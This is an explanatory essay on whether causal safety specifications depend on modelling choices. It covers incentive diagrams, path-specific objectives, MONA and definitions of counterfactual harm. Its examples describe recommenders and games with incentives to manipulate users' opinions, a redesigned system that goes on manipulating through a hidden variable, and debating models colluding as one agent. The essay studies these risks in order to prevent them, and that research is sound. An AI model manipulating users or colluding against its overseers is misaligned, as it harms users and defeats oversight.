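# Does dependence on modelling choices undermine causal safety specifications?

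## Causal models and the choices that go into them

A safety specification states the conditions under which an AI system counts as safe. Developers need one to know what to train a system for and what to test. Most are written behavioural specifications, which describe in ordinary language how an AI system should act. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company publishes for its own models, is an example. A rule in such a document might read "do not manipulate the user". Some researchers have tried to state such conditions mathematically. A causal safety specification is a condition on a system's behaviour or incentives that its author defines inside a causal model, which is a formal description of what influences what. For manipulation, the condition might read "the system has no incentive to change the user's preferences", with "incentive" defined exactly.

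Someone applying the written rule has to judge, case by case, whether a piece of persuasion amounts to manipulation. Applying the causal rule means first building a model of the system and then calculating the verdict from it, so a different model of the same system may yield a different verdict. Critics regard this dependence as a serious defect, while defenders count it as a merit.

Much of the research comes from the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members work at Google DeepMind and at universities including Oxford and Imperial College London. They argue for using causal models because ordinary statistics cannot express the concepts that matter for safety. In *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues argue that nobody can understand influence, intent, manipulation or harm without a causal model. Harm and intent, for instance, involve comparing what happened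 with what would have happened otherwise.

### One lawn, three questions

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, equations saying how each is produced from others, and a probability distribution over unobserved background factors. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which only the background factors are random. The equations are deterministic, so the values of the background factors determine all the others, and no variable influences itself through other variables. The equations also have a direction. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) compares the equals sign to an assignment in a computer program, where the right-hand side produces the left. An equation therefore can't be rearranged to treat a cause as the product of its effect.

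In a small example from Hammond and colleagues, a lawn has a sprinkler, which is on or off, and grass, which is green or not. Rain is the background factor, with a probability of 30 per cent. Under the first equation, the sprinkler runs exactly when it is not raining. Under the second, the grass is green exactly when it rains or the sprinkler runs. We can then ask three different questions about the grass that involve the sprinkler being off.

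Suppose first that a neighbour sees that the sprinkler is off. In this model it is off only when it rains, and rain makes the grass green, so P(green | off) = 1 and the neighbour can be certain that the grass is green. This is an inference from observation. The sprinkler being off is a reliable sign of rain, but it does not itself make the grass green.

Suppose instead that somebody disconnects the sprinkler whatever the weather. This is an intervention, which the modeller represents by replacing the sprinkler's equation with "off" and leaving the other equation alone. The grass is now green only if it rains, so the probability of green grass drops to 30 per cent. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(green | do(off)) = 0.3.

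The remaining question is counterfactual. Given that the sprinkler was on and the grass is green, would the grass have been green if the sprinkler had been off? To answer this, the modeller first uses the evidence to update the background factor. A running sprinkler means no rain, so the probability of rain falls from 30 per cent to zero. The modeller then replaces the sprinkler's equation with "off", as before. The grass is not green on a dry day with no sprinkler, so the answer is 0.

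So the same two equations and the same words, "the sprinkler is off", give 100, 30 and 0 per cent. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl ranks the three kinds of question in a hierarchy, from association to intervention to counterfactual. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls the corresponding activities seeing, doing and imagining. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but a model fit only for those two may not be able to answer counterfactual questions.

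*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out that interventional questions typically concern the future, whereas counterfactual questions concern alternatives to something that has already occurred. Counterfactual answers are therefore hard to check. The lawn question, for example, concerns the same lawn on the same day with and without its sprinkler, and nobody can observe both. A probability about what happens under two incompatible actions at once is called a cross-world quantity. The formal definitions of incentives and harm both use counterfactuals.

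### Adding an agent

The lawn model doesn't represent anyone's goals. To study incentives, a modeller needs a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph that marks some variables as an agent's decisions and others as its utility, the quantity it tries to make large. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. A decision has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, a rule for choosing based on what it knows, which then serves as the equation. If the lawn has an owner, Mr Jones, who sees the weather, controls the sprinkler and likes green grass, then running the sprinkler whenever it is dry is an optimal policy for him. The first equation of the lawn model could therefore be Mr Jones's policy.

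A recommender system is the recurring example in the safety literature. In the simplest version in *Agent Incentives*, the decision is which posts to show, and the utility is the number of clicks. Posts influence the user's opinion, and both influence clicks. The designers want the system to show posts that suit the user's interests, not to polarise the user so that their clicks become more predictable.

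An incentive criterion takes as input such a diagram and the name of the variable that the designers care about. Two such criteria matter most for safety. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when it can raise its utility by influencing that variable. In a later post of the working group's series, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this with a thought experiment in which the agent has two copies of its decision, one of which acts on the world only through that variable. The incentive is present if this copy affects the agent's utility. A response incentive is present when every optimal policy makes the decision depend causally on a given variable. Designers may welcome a response incentive, for instance when the variable is a shutdown button.

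Everitt and colleagues proved that, in models with a single decision, the arrows alone determine whether either sort of incentive is possible. Whether a particular system has that incentive also depends on the equations and probabilities. In both definitions, utility means whatever the system itself is optimising, and the agent optimises it perfectly.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm by comparing how a person fared with how that person would have fared under some default action. Besides a structural causal model of the situation, this requires a utility function, a default action and, if wanted, a restriction to certain causal paths. The utility function describes the preferences of the person affected, which may be entirely different from what the system is pursuing. Richens and colleagues say they have no general method for choosing the default,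 and they leave all these inputs to the practitioner. They compare this with medicine, where researchers must choose what to compare a drug with before they can say how effective it is.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) instead use a default level of utility, and an event can count as harmful only if the person ends up below it. But here too the modeller supplies the default, and they hold that anyone who ascribes harm has to justify both the default and the utility function.

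### The modelling choices

In a conference tutorial, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, drew the whole procedure as a passage from a real system to a causal model and from the model to a verdict on whether the system is safe, fair or beneficial. The passage from model to verdict is mathematics. The passage from system to model is where somebody has to decide things, and a modelling choice is anything the modeller must fix before the criterion gives a verdict. There are eight:

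1. Which variables to include. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, the definition of causation that Halpern and Hitchcock use makes both throws causes. Add variables for whose rock hit, and only Suzy's throw is a cause.

2. Which values the variables can take. A stuck door opens only to a hard push, while any push at all trips the burglar alarm. "Hard push or not" will do for a model of the door, but a model of door and alarm together needs a third value, for a gentle push.

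3. Which arrows to draw. Records showing that running sprinklers and green grass go together fit an arrow in either direction. Only if the arrow runs from sprinkler to grass will turning the sprinkler on do the lawn any good.

4. Which equations to write. Lightning strikes a forest, an arsonist drops a match, and the forest burns. If either is enough for a fire, the forest would have burned without the arsonist. If a fire takes both, it would not have. The arrows are identical in the two models.

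5. Which background factors to assume, and with what probabilities. Richens and colleagues describe two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Each treatment saves 80 per cent. With the first, nobody dies who would have lived untreated; with the second, one patient in ten does. Recovery rates cannot tell the treatments apart, because the difference lies in how unobserved facts about each patient tie the outcome with treatment to the outcome without it.

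6. Whose utility to use. A parent refuses a child an ice cream. Beckers and colleagues note that a modeller may want to judge this by the parent's view of what is good for the child, where the child's own preferences might make it a harm.

7. Which default to compare with. A customer leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, Beckers and colleagues find it natural to say that the customer harmed the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, they do not.

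8. Which causal paths to count. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. If the modeller counts every path, Bob is no worse off for Alice's theft, since without it Eve would have struck. Leave out the path that runs through Eve's behaviour, and Alice harmed him.

Every structural causal model includes variables, values, arrows, equations and background factors. Analysing incentives or harm also requires a utility, and only harm requires a default. Restricting the analysis to certain paths is optional in the scheme of Richens and colleagues, but Bob's case shows that leaving out the restriction is also a choice.

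These choices depend on one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), one variable is a direct cause of another only relative to a set of variables, and the direct arrow may disappear if a third variable is added between them. The model treats anything the modeller leaves out as fixed. The encyclopedia's model of a gas grill has no variable for oxygen, which is harmless as long as there is enough oxygen for a flame. A factor can also be background for one question and a variable for another, without either model being mistaken. Rain was a background factor while the lawn had only a sprinkler, but it becomes a variable in the diagram when Hammond and colleagues add Mr Jones, who looks at the weather before he decides.

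Some of these choices are more subjective than others. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that once a modeller has picked the variables, the world determines which equations among them are right, and experiments can in principle check the equations. They see no uniquely correct set of variables, and they describe the choice of variables as to some extent subjective. But they do not think every choice is acceptable. For example, a lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident has to be able to defend the model behind the claim, and the opposing lawyer needs to know what counts as a fair objection to it.

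A reader of Hammond and colleagues raised this point in the comments, writing that something has to decide how to divide the world into parts, and that an AI system may not divide it as people do. In reply, the authors' side granted that causality is "frame dependent", with the variables supplying the frame. They added that the same difficulty affects every use of words to refer to things, so causality is "no worse than natural language". Both the objection and the reply can be generalised to causal specifications as a whole.

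According to the relocation argument, a system can't be judged against a causal specification until someone has chosen a model, and the same system can pass under one model and fail under another. If so, the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people actually want) has only moved to the choice of model, where it is just as hard.

The explicitness argument starts from the claim that every specification rests on assumptions about what causes what, whose interests count and what to compare an outcome with. Someone writing a causal specification has to state these assumptions so that others can test or dispute them, while someone writing a rule like "do not manipulate the user" can leave them unstated.

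## How verdicts about incentives depend on the diagram

Verdicts about incentives need no default, but they do depend on the diagram, and in the smallest examples a single arrow decides them.

### Two definitions and their tests

A response incentive on a variable X requires every optimal policy to respond to X. Everitt and colleagues define a policy as responding to X if forcing X to some value would change the decision for some setting of the background factors. If an agent could ignore X and do just as well, there is no response incentive on X, even if some optimal policies respond to it.

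To test for a response incentive on X, the modeller deletes every arrow into the decision from a useless observation. An observation is useless if someone who already knew the decision and the agent's other observations would learn nothing more from it about the utility that the decision can affect. If a directed path from X to the decision remains, such an incentive is possible.

Everitt and colleagues apply this to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, race influences which school a student attends, the school influences the student's education, and education influences the grade. Gender does not influence grades in the diagram, so the modeller deletes its arrow into the prediction. Race still affects the prediction through the school. The predictor may therefore have an incentive to respond to race, though not to gender, and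 the university can remove that incentive by withholding the name of the school. But the example assumes that gender has no effect on grades. If the modeller had drawn an arrow from gender to grades, gender would count as useful information, and the predictor could also have an incentive to respond to it.

To define an instrumental control incentive on X, let X_d be the value that X would have taken if the agent had made decision d, and let U(X_d) be the utility if X took that value while the decision itself stayed as it was. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, spell out the condition in full. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some information c that the agent might have when it decides, and some alternative decision d, such that

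E[U(X_d) | c] ≠ E[U | c].

An agent has a control incentive on X when its expected utility would change if X alone reacted as though the agent had decided differently. Such an incentive is possible exactly when the diagram has a directed path from the decision through X to the utility.

In the recommender example, the path from posts through opinions to clicks allows a control incentive on opinions. To remove it, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for predicted rather than actual clicks, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. No path from posts to the reward then runs through the user's later opinions, so the test rules out a control incentive on them. The system still has an incentive to choose posts that suit the user, because these raise predicted clicks. But the model must predict what the original user would click. If the designers train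 it on people whom earlier posts have already changed, its predictions will reflect the effect they wanted to exclude.

A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, because whether the incentive exists also depends on the equations. If there is no path, no equations that fit the diagram can produce an incentive. A verdict of "no incentive" is therefore more informative, and it depends entirely on which arrows the modeller left out.

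### One behaviour, two diagrams

Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), shows that a verdict about incentives can depend on whether the diagram includes a single arrow. An agent chooses D, which is 0 or 1, and a variable W copies the choice, so W = D. In one model the utility is U = W + D, and the diagram has an arrow from W to U. In the other model U = 2D, and the diagram lacks that arrow.

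| | U = W + D | U = 2D |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses D = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent chooses D = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent chooses D = 1, somebody forces W = 0 | 1 | 2 |

The two models give the same values of D, W and U with the same probabilities, whatever policy the agent follows. The best choice is D = 1 in both. But only the model with U = W + D has a control incentive on W. If the agent chose D = 1 but W took the value it would have had under D = 0 (the bottom row of the table), utility would drop from 2 to 1 in that model and stay at 2 in the other.

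Suppose D is the choice of posts, W the user's opinion and U the number of clicks. Records of an ordinary deployment would fit both models equally well. A designer who happened to draw the diagram without the arrow would conclude that the recommender had no incentive to change opinions. Discovering the mistake would require changing a user's opinion while holding the posts fixed. Following an established convention would not have protected the designer either. Carey points out that some older literature on influence diagrams uses a weaker notion of causality, under which both diagrams count as causal.

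His other pair concerns response incentives. The agent sees W before it decides, and U = W + D. Another variable, Y, always equals W. In the first diagram, chance sets Y and Y determines W; in the second, chance sets W and W determines Y. Again, every policy produces the same probabilities in both models. But Y has a path to the decision only in the first diagram, where it determines W, so a response incentive on Y is possible only there.

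The difference between the models is only a possibility with these equations, because D = 1 is best whatever W is, so the agent can ignore W. It becomes actual if the agent instead earns 1 for matching W and 0 otherwise, because its best policy is then to copy W. If somebody now sets Y by hand, the decision follows Y in the model where Y causes W and does not respond to Y in the other. Suppose Y is a shutdown button and W is the signal that reaches the agent. The designers want the button to cause the signal, but the fact that the two have always agreed is no evidence that it does.

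In both of Carey's pairs, the two diagrams disagree about a matter of fact. At most one of them fits the system, and an intervention would show which. A designer who picks the wrong diagram has made a factual error. The verdict therefore depends on the diagram in a weaker sense than the relocation argument needs, but the error is still dangerous because the system's normal behaviour doesn't reveal it.

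### Choosing what the agent should not use

Other modelling choices have no right answer that an intervention could reveal. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns the redesign of the recommender into a general method that depends on two decisions by the designer.

The designer first names the delicate part of the environment. A variable is delicate if it is hard to say which of its values are good and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. The designer then trains the agent on a path-specific objective, which credits an action only with effects that reach the reward without passing through the delicate variable. In practice, the score for an action is the utility that would follow if the delicate variable had evolved as it would under some default action. The action being scored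 can't change that value. No path therefore runs from the decision through the delicate variable to the utility in the diagram that describes the training objective, so by the control test, the agent has no incentive to influence that variable.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. If the designers declare the person's position delicate and score every action as though the person stayed on the path, the short path earns nothing and the agent takes the long one. The agent still responds to the person's actual position, so if the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short path.

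The designer must also decide how the delicate variable would have evolved without the agent's influence. They can simulate it under a policy that people trust, forecast it from its previous value, or freeze it at its present value. This choice can change the scores. If the designer of the ice-cream agent forecast that the person was about to go for a swim, the short path would score 10, and the agent would walk up to a path that was still blocked. So this method brings a default back into the analysis of incentives.

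They also tried the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. They treated users' preferences as delicate and users' loyalty to the platform as ordinary, because they thought a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. All three ways of forecasting preferences slowed the drift in users' tastes compared with ordinary training, without a meaningful loss of accuracy, while loyalty changed about as fast as before. But tastes drifted even when recommendations were random, because exposure alone changes them in this simulation.

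So removing the incentive is not enough to make the system safe. The delicate variable must also be stable, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do harm, and Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is hard to prove. The other obstacles they mention include uncertainty about "how to carve up reality" into variables and the complicated ethical decision of what counts as delicate.

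Loyalty shows why the ethical decision matters. Someone who regards cultivating loyalty as a form of manipulation would mark loyalty as delicate too, train a different agent, and deny that the original one was safe. No experiment on users could settle that dispute. The relocation argument is right about where the difficulty ends up. With this method, designers don't have to say which preferences users should have, but they must still say which parts of a user's life the system may use as a means.

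### Variables hidden in an arrow

A different objection to the redesigned recommender concerns variables left out of the diagram. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) applies the design to a mobile game in which the system picks opponents for new players and earns money when players buy weapons. The system can match a newcomer with a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon, so that the newcomer loses, attributes the loss to the weapon and buys one. To remove the incentive to distort the newcomer's ranking of the weapons, the designers score each match by what the newcomer would have bought with their original ranking.

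Suppose the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. The newcomer learns the same thing about fighting with swords from either opponent. With the original ranking, the newcomer would buy the cheaper sword in both cases, so the redesign works because the system gains nothing by sending the opponent with the flashy sword.

In another version of the example, an expensive mace replaces the flashy sword and is again no better than the longsword. A newcomer who loses to a mace comes to overrate maces and also starts to learn how to use one. To score this match, the system has to predict what a player who had learned to use maces but kept the original ranking would buy. Its data include no such player, because everyone who learned to use maces also came to overrate them. The data therefore fit both the hypothesis that rankings drive purchases and the hypothesis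 that skills do. If the system's model uses the skills hypothesis, it predicts that the player will buy the mace anyway, and the system goes on matching newcomers with mace-wielders as if the designers had changed nothing.

The original diagram has no variable for skill, so the direct arrow from the match to the purchase includes skill's effect. If the modeller adds skill as a separate variable, a path runs through it and the control test finds a possible incentive there. As a commenter on the post noticed, the example is therefore consistent with the theorem behind the test, but it undermines the inference from "no incentive to control rankings" to "no manipulation".

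In the comments, one of the diagram's authors agreed that the agent may still change a variable as a side effect even if the variable has no control incentive, which was why they had added "instrumental" to the name. Armstrong answered that the danger went beyond side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The author acknowledged that there might be "some interesting subtleties" there. Carey's thesis has since added the impact incentive, a broader concept covering both side effects and influence that serves the agent's goal.

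A defender of the redesign could state the missing condition, which is that the rankings must not be closely correlated with anything else that the match changes and that affects purchases. But this condition concerns variables absent from the diagram, and a reader can check it only by thinking of them. This limits the explicitness argument, because a causal diagram contains only the assumptions that its author thought to represent. Still, a direct arrow from decision to utility gives critics a place to ask what lies in between, as Armstrong and Gorman did.

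### How much to put into one node

The nodes of a diagram can hide details of a system, as its arrows can. In 2019 researchers published causal influence diagrams of several proposed designs for safe AI, to compare them. A reader objected that each node stood for a complicated function, and that the contents of the nodes usually held far more information about a system than the connections between them. The reader added that people divide systems into nodes in different ways, so two diagrams might not be comparable. The reader's example was a pair of diagrams for two training schemes, one in which an AI system infers human preferences from human behaviour and one that builds up a capable system through repeated supervised learning.

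One of the diagrams' authors replied that how much to include in each node was definitely a modelling choice. Most of the diagrams had gone through several rounds of splitting and combining nodes to bring out the key dynamics of each design. The author held that the two training schemes were already different kinds of thing, one a broad idea and the other a fairly detailed procedure, and that the diagrams reflected this.

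The reply is reasonable if the purpose is to explain a design, but a safety verdict requires more because packing can change the result of the test. Suppose posts affect a user's browsing history, which doesn't affect clicks, and the user's age affects clicks but isn't affected by posts. Neither variable lies on a path from posts to clicks. If the modeller combines them into one node called "user profile", a path runs from posts through the profile to clicks, and a control incentive on the profile becomes possible. The equations would show that this is a false alarm. A modeller can also pack the user's opinion into the arrow from posts to clicks. The model still predicts clicks correctly, but the modeller can no longer apply the test to opinions.

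### One agent or several

The modeller also decides which parts of a system count as agents, and this choice can matter in actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward that each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. The action changes the state of the environment, and the state determines the reward. The critic's utility depends on the accuracy of its predictions, while the actor's utility depends on the critic's prediction for the action it takes.

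If the modeller treats actor and critic as separate agents and applies the single-agent test to each, neither has a control incentive on the state. The actor's action changes the state, but the actor's utility is the critic's prediction, which doesn't depend on the state that follows. The critic's utility depends on the reward, but the critic has no influence on the state. Even so, the whole system steers the environment towards states with high rewards.

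According to *Discovering Agents* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had used this system to question the reliability of incentive analysis, because it seemed reasonable to draw the system without treating the actor as an agent. The paper answers that the correct diagram contains two agents, so the single-agent test does not apply to it. This avoids a wrong verdict but leaves the designer without any verdict on the system as a whole.

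Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, give a condition for merging the actor and critic into one agent. A coarse model is a valid summary of a detailed one if corresponding interventions in both lead to the same results. Suppose that one action leads to a rewarding state with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2. The critic learns these probabilities, and the actor picks the action with 0.9. If somebody swaps the probabilities, the critic's predictions swap and so does the actor's choice. A single agent that maximised reward directly would behave in the same way, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds in general for their one-step system. In the merged diagram a path runs from action through state to reward, so a control incentive on the state is possible, whereas the two-agent diagram rules it out.

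Their condition makes this choice partly empirical. In a simulation, five countries with 1,000 citizens in total voted on how much to pollute. Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' preferences to see whether a model with one agent per country could predict the results, and compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before the change. The model's errors were 95 per cent smaller than the baseline's when payments gave citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and about 89 per cent smaller with median voting. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the errors were 9 per cent larger, so there was little point in treating a country as an agent.

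The condition depends in turn on an assumption about how the parts reason. Two agents with the same utility might earn 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1 and nothing if they differ. If each only responds optimally to the other's current choice, they can get stuck at 0, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent would always choose 1 for both, so the modeller may not merge them. If each instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1 and the merger is valid. The most relevant possible application here is to groups of language-model agents. For example, in safety schemes where two models debate in front of a judge, debaters who colluded would in effect be one agent with a goal of its own. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest such uses but do not test them.

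Even the verdict that a system contains an agent can depend on how the modeller draws the system. *Discovering Agents* describes an algorithm that finds agents in causal models with extra variables for mechanisms, the rules that set the values of the ordinary variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that a modeller can write the same causal model with or without these extra variables, and that the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. The measure it proposes avoids this problem by using ordinary causal models.

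### What a system's design can settle

Everitt and colleagues concede that their method requires the modeller to know the causal relationships between the variables. They argue that this is true of causal models in general, and that the difficulty is smaller for incentives because many of the relationships follow directly from how the designers build the agent and its objective.

The answer works well for some training methods. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that come after it. *MONA* (2025) presents a method that gives an action credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's approval of that step. A theorem in the paper applies the control test to both methods. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a control incentive is possible on every later state and reward. Under MONA, control incentives are possible only on the state that the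 action directly brings about and on the two rewards for that step. The other arrows are missing because the training procedure doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier actions, so a modeller doesn't have to guess whether to draw them.

A trained language-model agent is a harder case. Suppose a company trains a model by reinforcement learning on users' ratings, then deploys it as an assistant that can search the web and send messages. The developers know what text the model receives and how a rating becomes a training reward, because they set up both. They can't learn from the design whether a reply changes what a user believes, whether a changed belief leads to a higher rating, or how a message affects its recipient, because these are facts about people. The design therefore settles the arrows at either end of the diagram, but the paths that matter for manipulation run through the middle.

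However, one missing arrow is enough to break a path, and designers can sometimes ensure that no arrow runs from the user's reactions to the reward. If the training reward came from a fixed evaluator that had no access to those reactions, no path from reply to reward could run through the user's beliefs, even if the reply changed them. This is the same idea as the recommender's predicted clicks, and it has the same condition that influence on users must not affect the evaluator through its training data.

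This still settles only what the training rewards. The definition of a control incentive refers to the utility that the agent actually maximises, and developers may not calculate any reward once training is over. The 2019 diagrams were accompanied by the claim that agents in deployment behave as if they were optimising the training reward. A reader objected that trained agents often pursue something else, and one of the authors agreed that they should probably weaken the claim. For a deployed language model, the utility node is therefore a hypothesis about what the model maximises. Developers also cannot simply look up the missing arrows inside the system, because most cutting-edge systems do not use causal models, as Carey wrote in 2024.

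A cautious developer would respond by drawing every arrow that might exist. For the assistant, that means arrows from replies to beliefs and from beliefs to ratings, and under the test a control incentive on beliefs is then possible. The result would be the same for almost any assistant whose training depends on users' reactions, whether mildly flattering or thoroughly manipulative. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help compare the strength of different incentives.

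Carey's first pair of diagrams shows the limitation. Write the utility as U = D + cW, with c positive. The agent still does best to choose D = 1, and forcing W to 0 now lowers its utility by c. The diagram and the test result are the same whether c is a thousandth or a thousand, but losing its influence on W would take away almost none of the agent's utility in the first case and nearly all of it in the second. Measuring c means working out the utility when the agent makes one decision and W behaves as if it had made another, which is a cross-world quantity. Carey thinks this limits how useful the graphical tests are for safety, because many of the behaviours people care about depend on exactly how one variable responds to another.

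## How verdicts about harm depend on the default, the options and the paths

According to the counterfactual comparative account, the most popular account of harm in philosophy, an action or event harms a person if and only if the person would have been better off, on balance, without it. The account has well-known counterexamples. Beckers and colleagues quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved concepts. Like Richens and colleagues, they think causal models can provide a workable definition of harm, but the two groups' definitions give different verdicts even in simple cases.

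### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues keep the comparative account, with the modeller's default action, written ā, as the alternative. Suppose the agent took action a in circumstances x, and outcome y followed. The harm is then

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over the outcomes y′ that might have followed the default action. The modeller works out the probability of each y′ in the same way as the answer to the counterfactual question about the lawn. The max{0, …} term counts only the cases in which the person would have been better off. Averaging h over the possible outcomes gives the harm to expect from an action before anyone takes it. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities the other way round.

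Their two treatments both raise survival from 50 to 80 per cent. In the underlying model, patients differ in three hidden, independent ways. Half would recover untreated, 40 per cent don't respond to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are fatally allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 1 cures everyone who responds and does nothing to the rest, so it leaves only those who neither respond nor would have recovered untreated to die (0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent). Treatment 2 cures everyone except the allergic patients, whom it kills.

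Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the default be no treatment. Expected harm is the probability that a patient dies after treatment but would have recovered without it. With treatment 1 this never happens, so the harm is 0. With treatment 2 it happens to allergic patients who would have recovered on their own, so the harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The expected benefit is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is therefore 0.3 for both, which equals the gain in survival over no treatment.

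Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, the difference in expected utility between an action and the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore willing to cause any amount of harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. To make an agent more cautious, they have it maximise U − λh instead, where U is utility, h is harm and λ is the extra weight given to harm.

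Treatment 1's expected harm of zero depends on the default. If the default is treatment 2, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0.16, because 20 per cent of patients die under treatment 1 and treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them. If the default is treatment 1, treatment 2 also has an expected harm of 0.16. So the treatments differ in expected harm when the default is no treatment, but not when each is compared with the other.

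### Why scoring outcomes is not enough

Adjusting the reward instead of using counterfactuals can fail to prevent harm when conditions change. Suppose treatment 2 is the harmful one, and the designer scores a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1. The agent then chooses treatment 1. If the two treatments later swap their effects, the agent goes on choosing treatment 1, and one patient in ten now dies who would have lived untreated. Retraining doesn't help, because both treatments still save 80 per cent of patients, so the outcome statistics are the same as before the swap.

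Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. For any objective that scores only actions, circumstances and outcomes, some change in how actions produce outcomes will make a strictly harmful policy optimal, even if the agent retrains after the change. The proof assumes that there are a default and two other actions, and that the worst outcome of each is worse than the best outcome of either of the others. By contrast, maximising U − λh never leads to a strictly harmful action, for any positive λ.

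The theorem is a good reason to use a causal model, but it doesn't show which one to use. "Harm" in the theorem means harm relative to a default, and the result holds whichever default the modeller picks. The theorem also proves only that a damaging change exists, not that such changes are common.

They applied the method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a statistical model of how symptoms respond to the dose, based on randomised trials. The default was a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest expected improvement was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose could remove 90 per cent of the expected harm while losing 2 per cent of the improvement. However, utility in this model covers only symptom severity, so "harm" means that a patient's symptoms improved less than they would have without the drug, and side effects don't count.

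### A definition based on causes

Beckers and colleagues object to the comparison at the centre of the counterfactual account. In an example they take from Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm.

Their own definition has three conditions. An action harms a person if the first two hold, and strictly harms the person if all three hold for the same alternative action:

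- H1: the person's actual utility is below the default utility.
- H2: the action, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.
- H3: if the agent had taken that alternative, the person would have ended up no worse off than they actually did.

"Caused" in H2 means actual causation. To test for it, the modeller switches to the alternative action and may hold any other variables at their actual values. If the outcome changes for some choice of held variables, the action was a cause.

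The verdict on the heart attack then depends on the variables, as it did for Suzy's and Billy's rocks. Suppose the model's only variables are whether Batman has a heart attack, whether the cannonball hits him and whether he dies. Without the heart attack he still dies, even if the modeller holds fixed that the cannonball hits him, so the heart attack doesn't count as a cause of his death. Now add variables for whether he dies of the heart attack and whether the cannonball kills him. The cannonball doesn't in fact kill him, because he is already dead when it arrives. If the modeller holds that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death in this model, and it harmed him if the default is being alive.

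Both models are accurate about what they include, but the smaller one leaves out how Batman died, which is what the question is about. So the larger model is better, even though the choice of variables can reverse the verdict here.

In the companion paper *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) extend the definition to amounts of harm. They subtract the actual utility from the default utility or the utility of the better outcome, whichever is lower. If there are several better outcomes to compare with, they use the largest difference. They apply this to the two treatments, taking the default to be a cured patient.

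| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Die, but would have lived with the other treatment | 16 | 16 |
| Die, and would have died whatever the doctor did | 4 | 4 |
| Count as harmed for Richens and colleagues | 0 | 10 |
| Count as harmed for Beckers and colleagues | 16 | 20 |

(With treatment 2, the ten who would have lived untreated are among the sixteen who would have lived with treatment 1.)

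Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of alternatives to compare a treatment with. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with everything else the doctor could have done, so treatment 1 harms the 16 patients whom treatment 2 would have saved. The gap between 16 and 20 comes from the four patients who die whatever the doctor does, because only treatment 2 causes their deaths. Under treatment 1 the disease kills them, but under treatment 2 the allergic reaction kills them before the disease can, just as the heart attack killed Batman before the cannonball could.

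### Same causes, different defaults

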